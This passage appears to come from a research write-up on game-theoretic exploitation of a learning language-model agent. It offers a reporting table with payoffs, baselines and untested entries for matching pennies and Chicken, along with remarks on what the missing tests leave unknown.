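A report needs few entries to avoid these errors. The form below uses the results from matching pennies and Chicken as an example.

| Entry | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | gemma-2-2b-it, learning after each episode | The same |
| Exploiter's advantage | Trained across several of the agent's updates, with a count of past outcomes | The same |
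| Baselines | Value of 0 | Security level of 1, mutual swerving at 2 |
| Payoffs, agent and exploiter | −0.99 and 0.99 | 1.01 and 2.98 |
| Payoffs of two ordinary learners | 0.03 and −0.03 | 2.00 each, but 3 and 1 in single runs |
| Shortfall from value or security level | 0.99 | None |
| Shortfall from fair baseline | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Result with a reciprocator | Not needed | Not tested |
| Result for a frozen copy of the agent | Not tested | Not tested |
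| Training runs with the exploiter | 5 | 5 |
| Invalid moves | 0.1% | 1% |

Because some entries are marked "not tested", we can't tell whether the agent would cooperate with a fair partner in Chicken, or whether part of its loss in matching pennies came from a fixed habit rather than from the opponent steering its choices.
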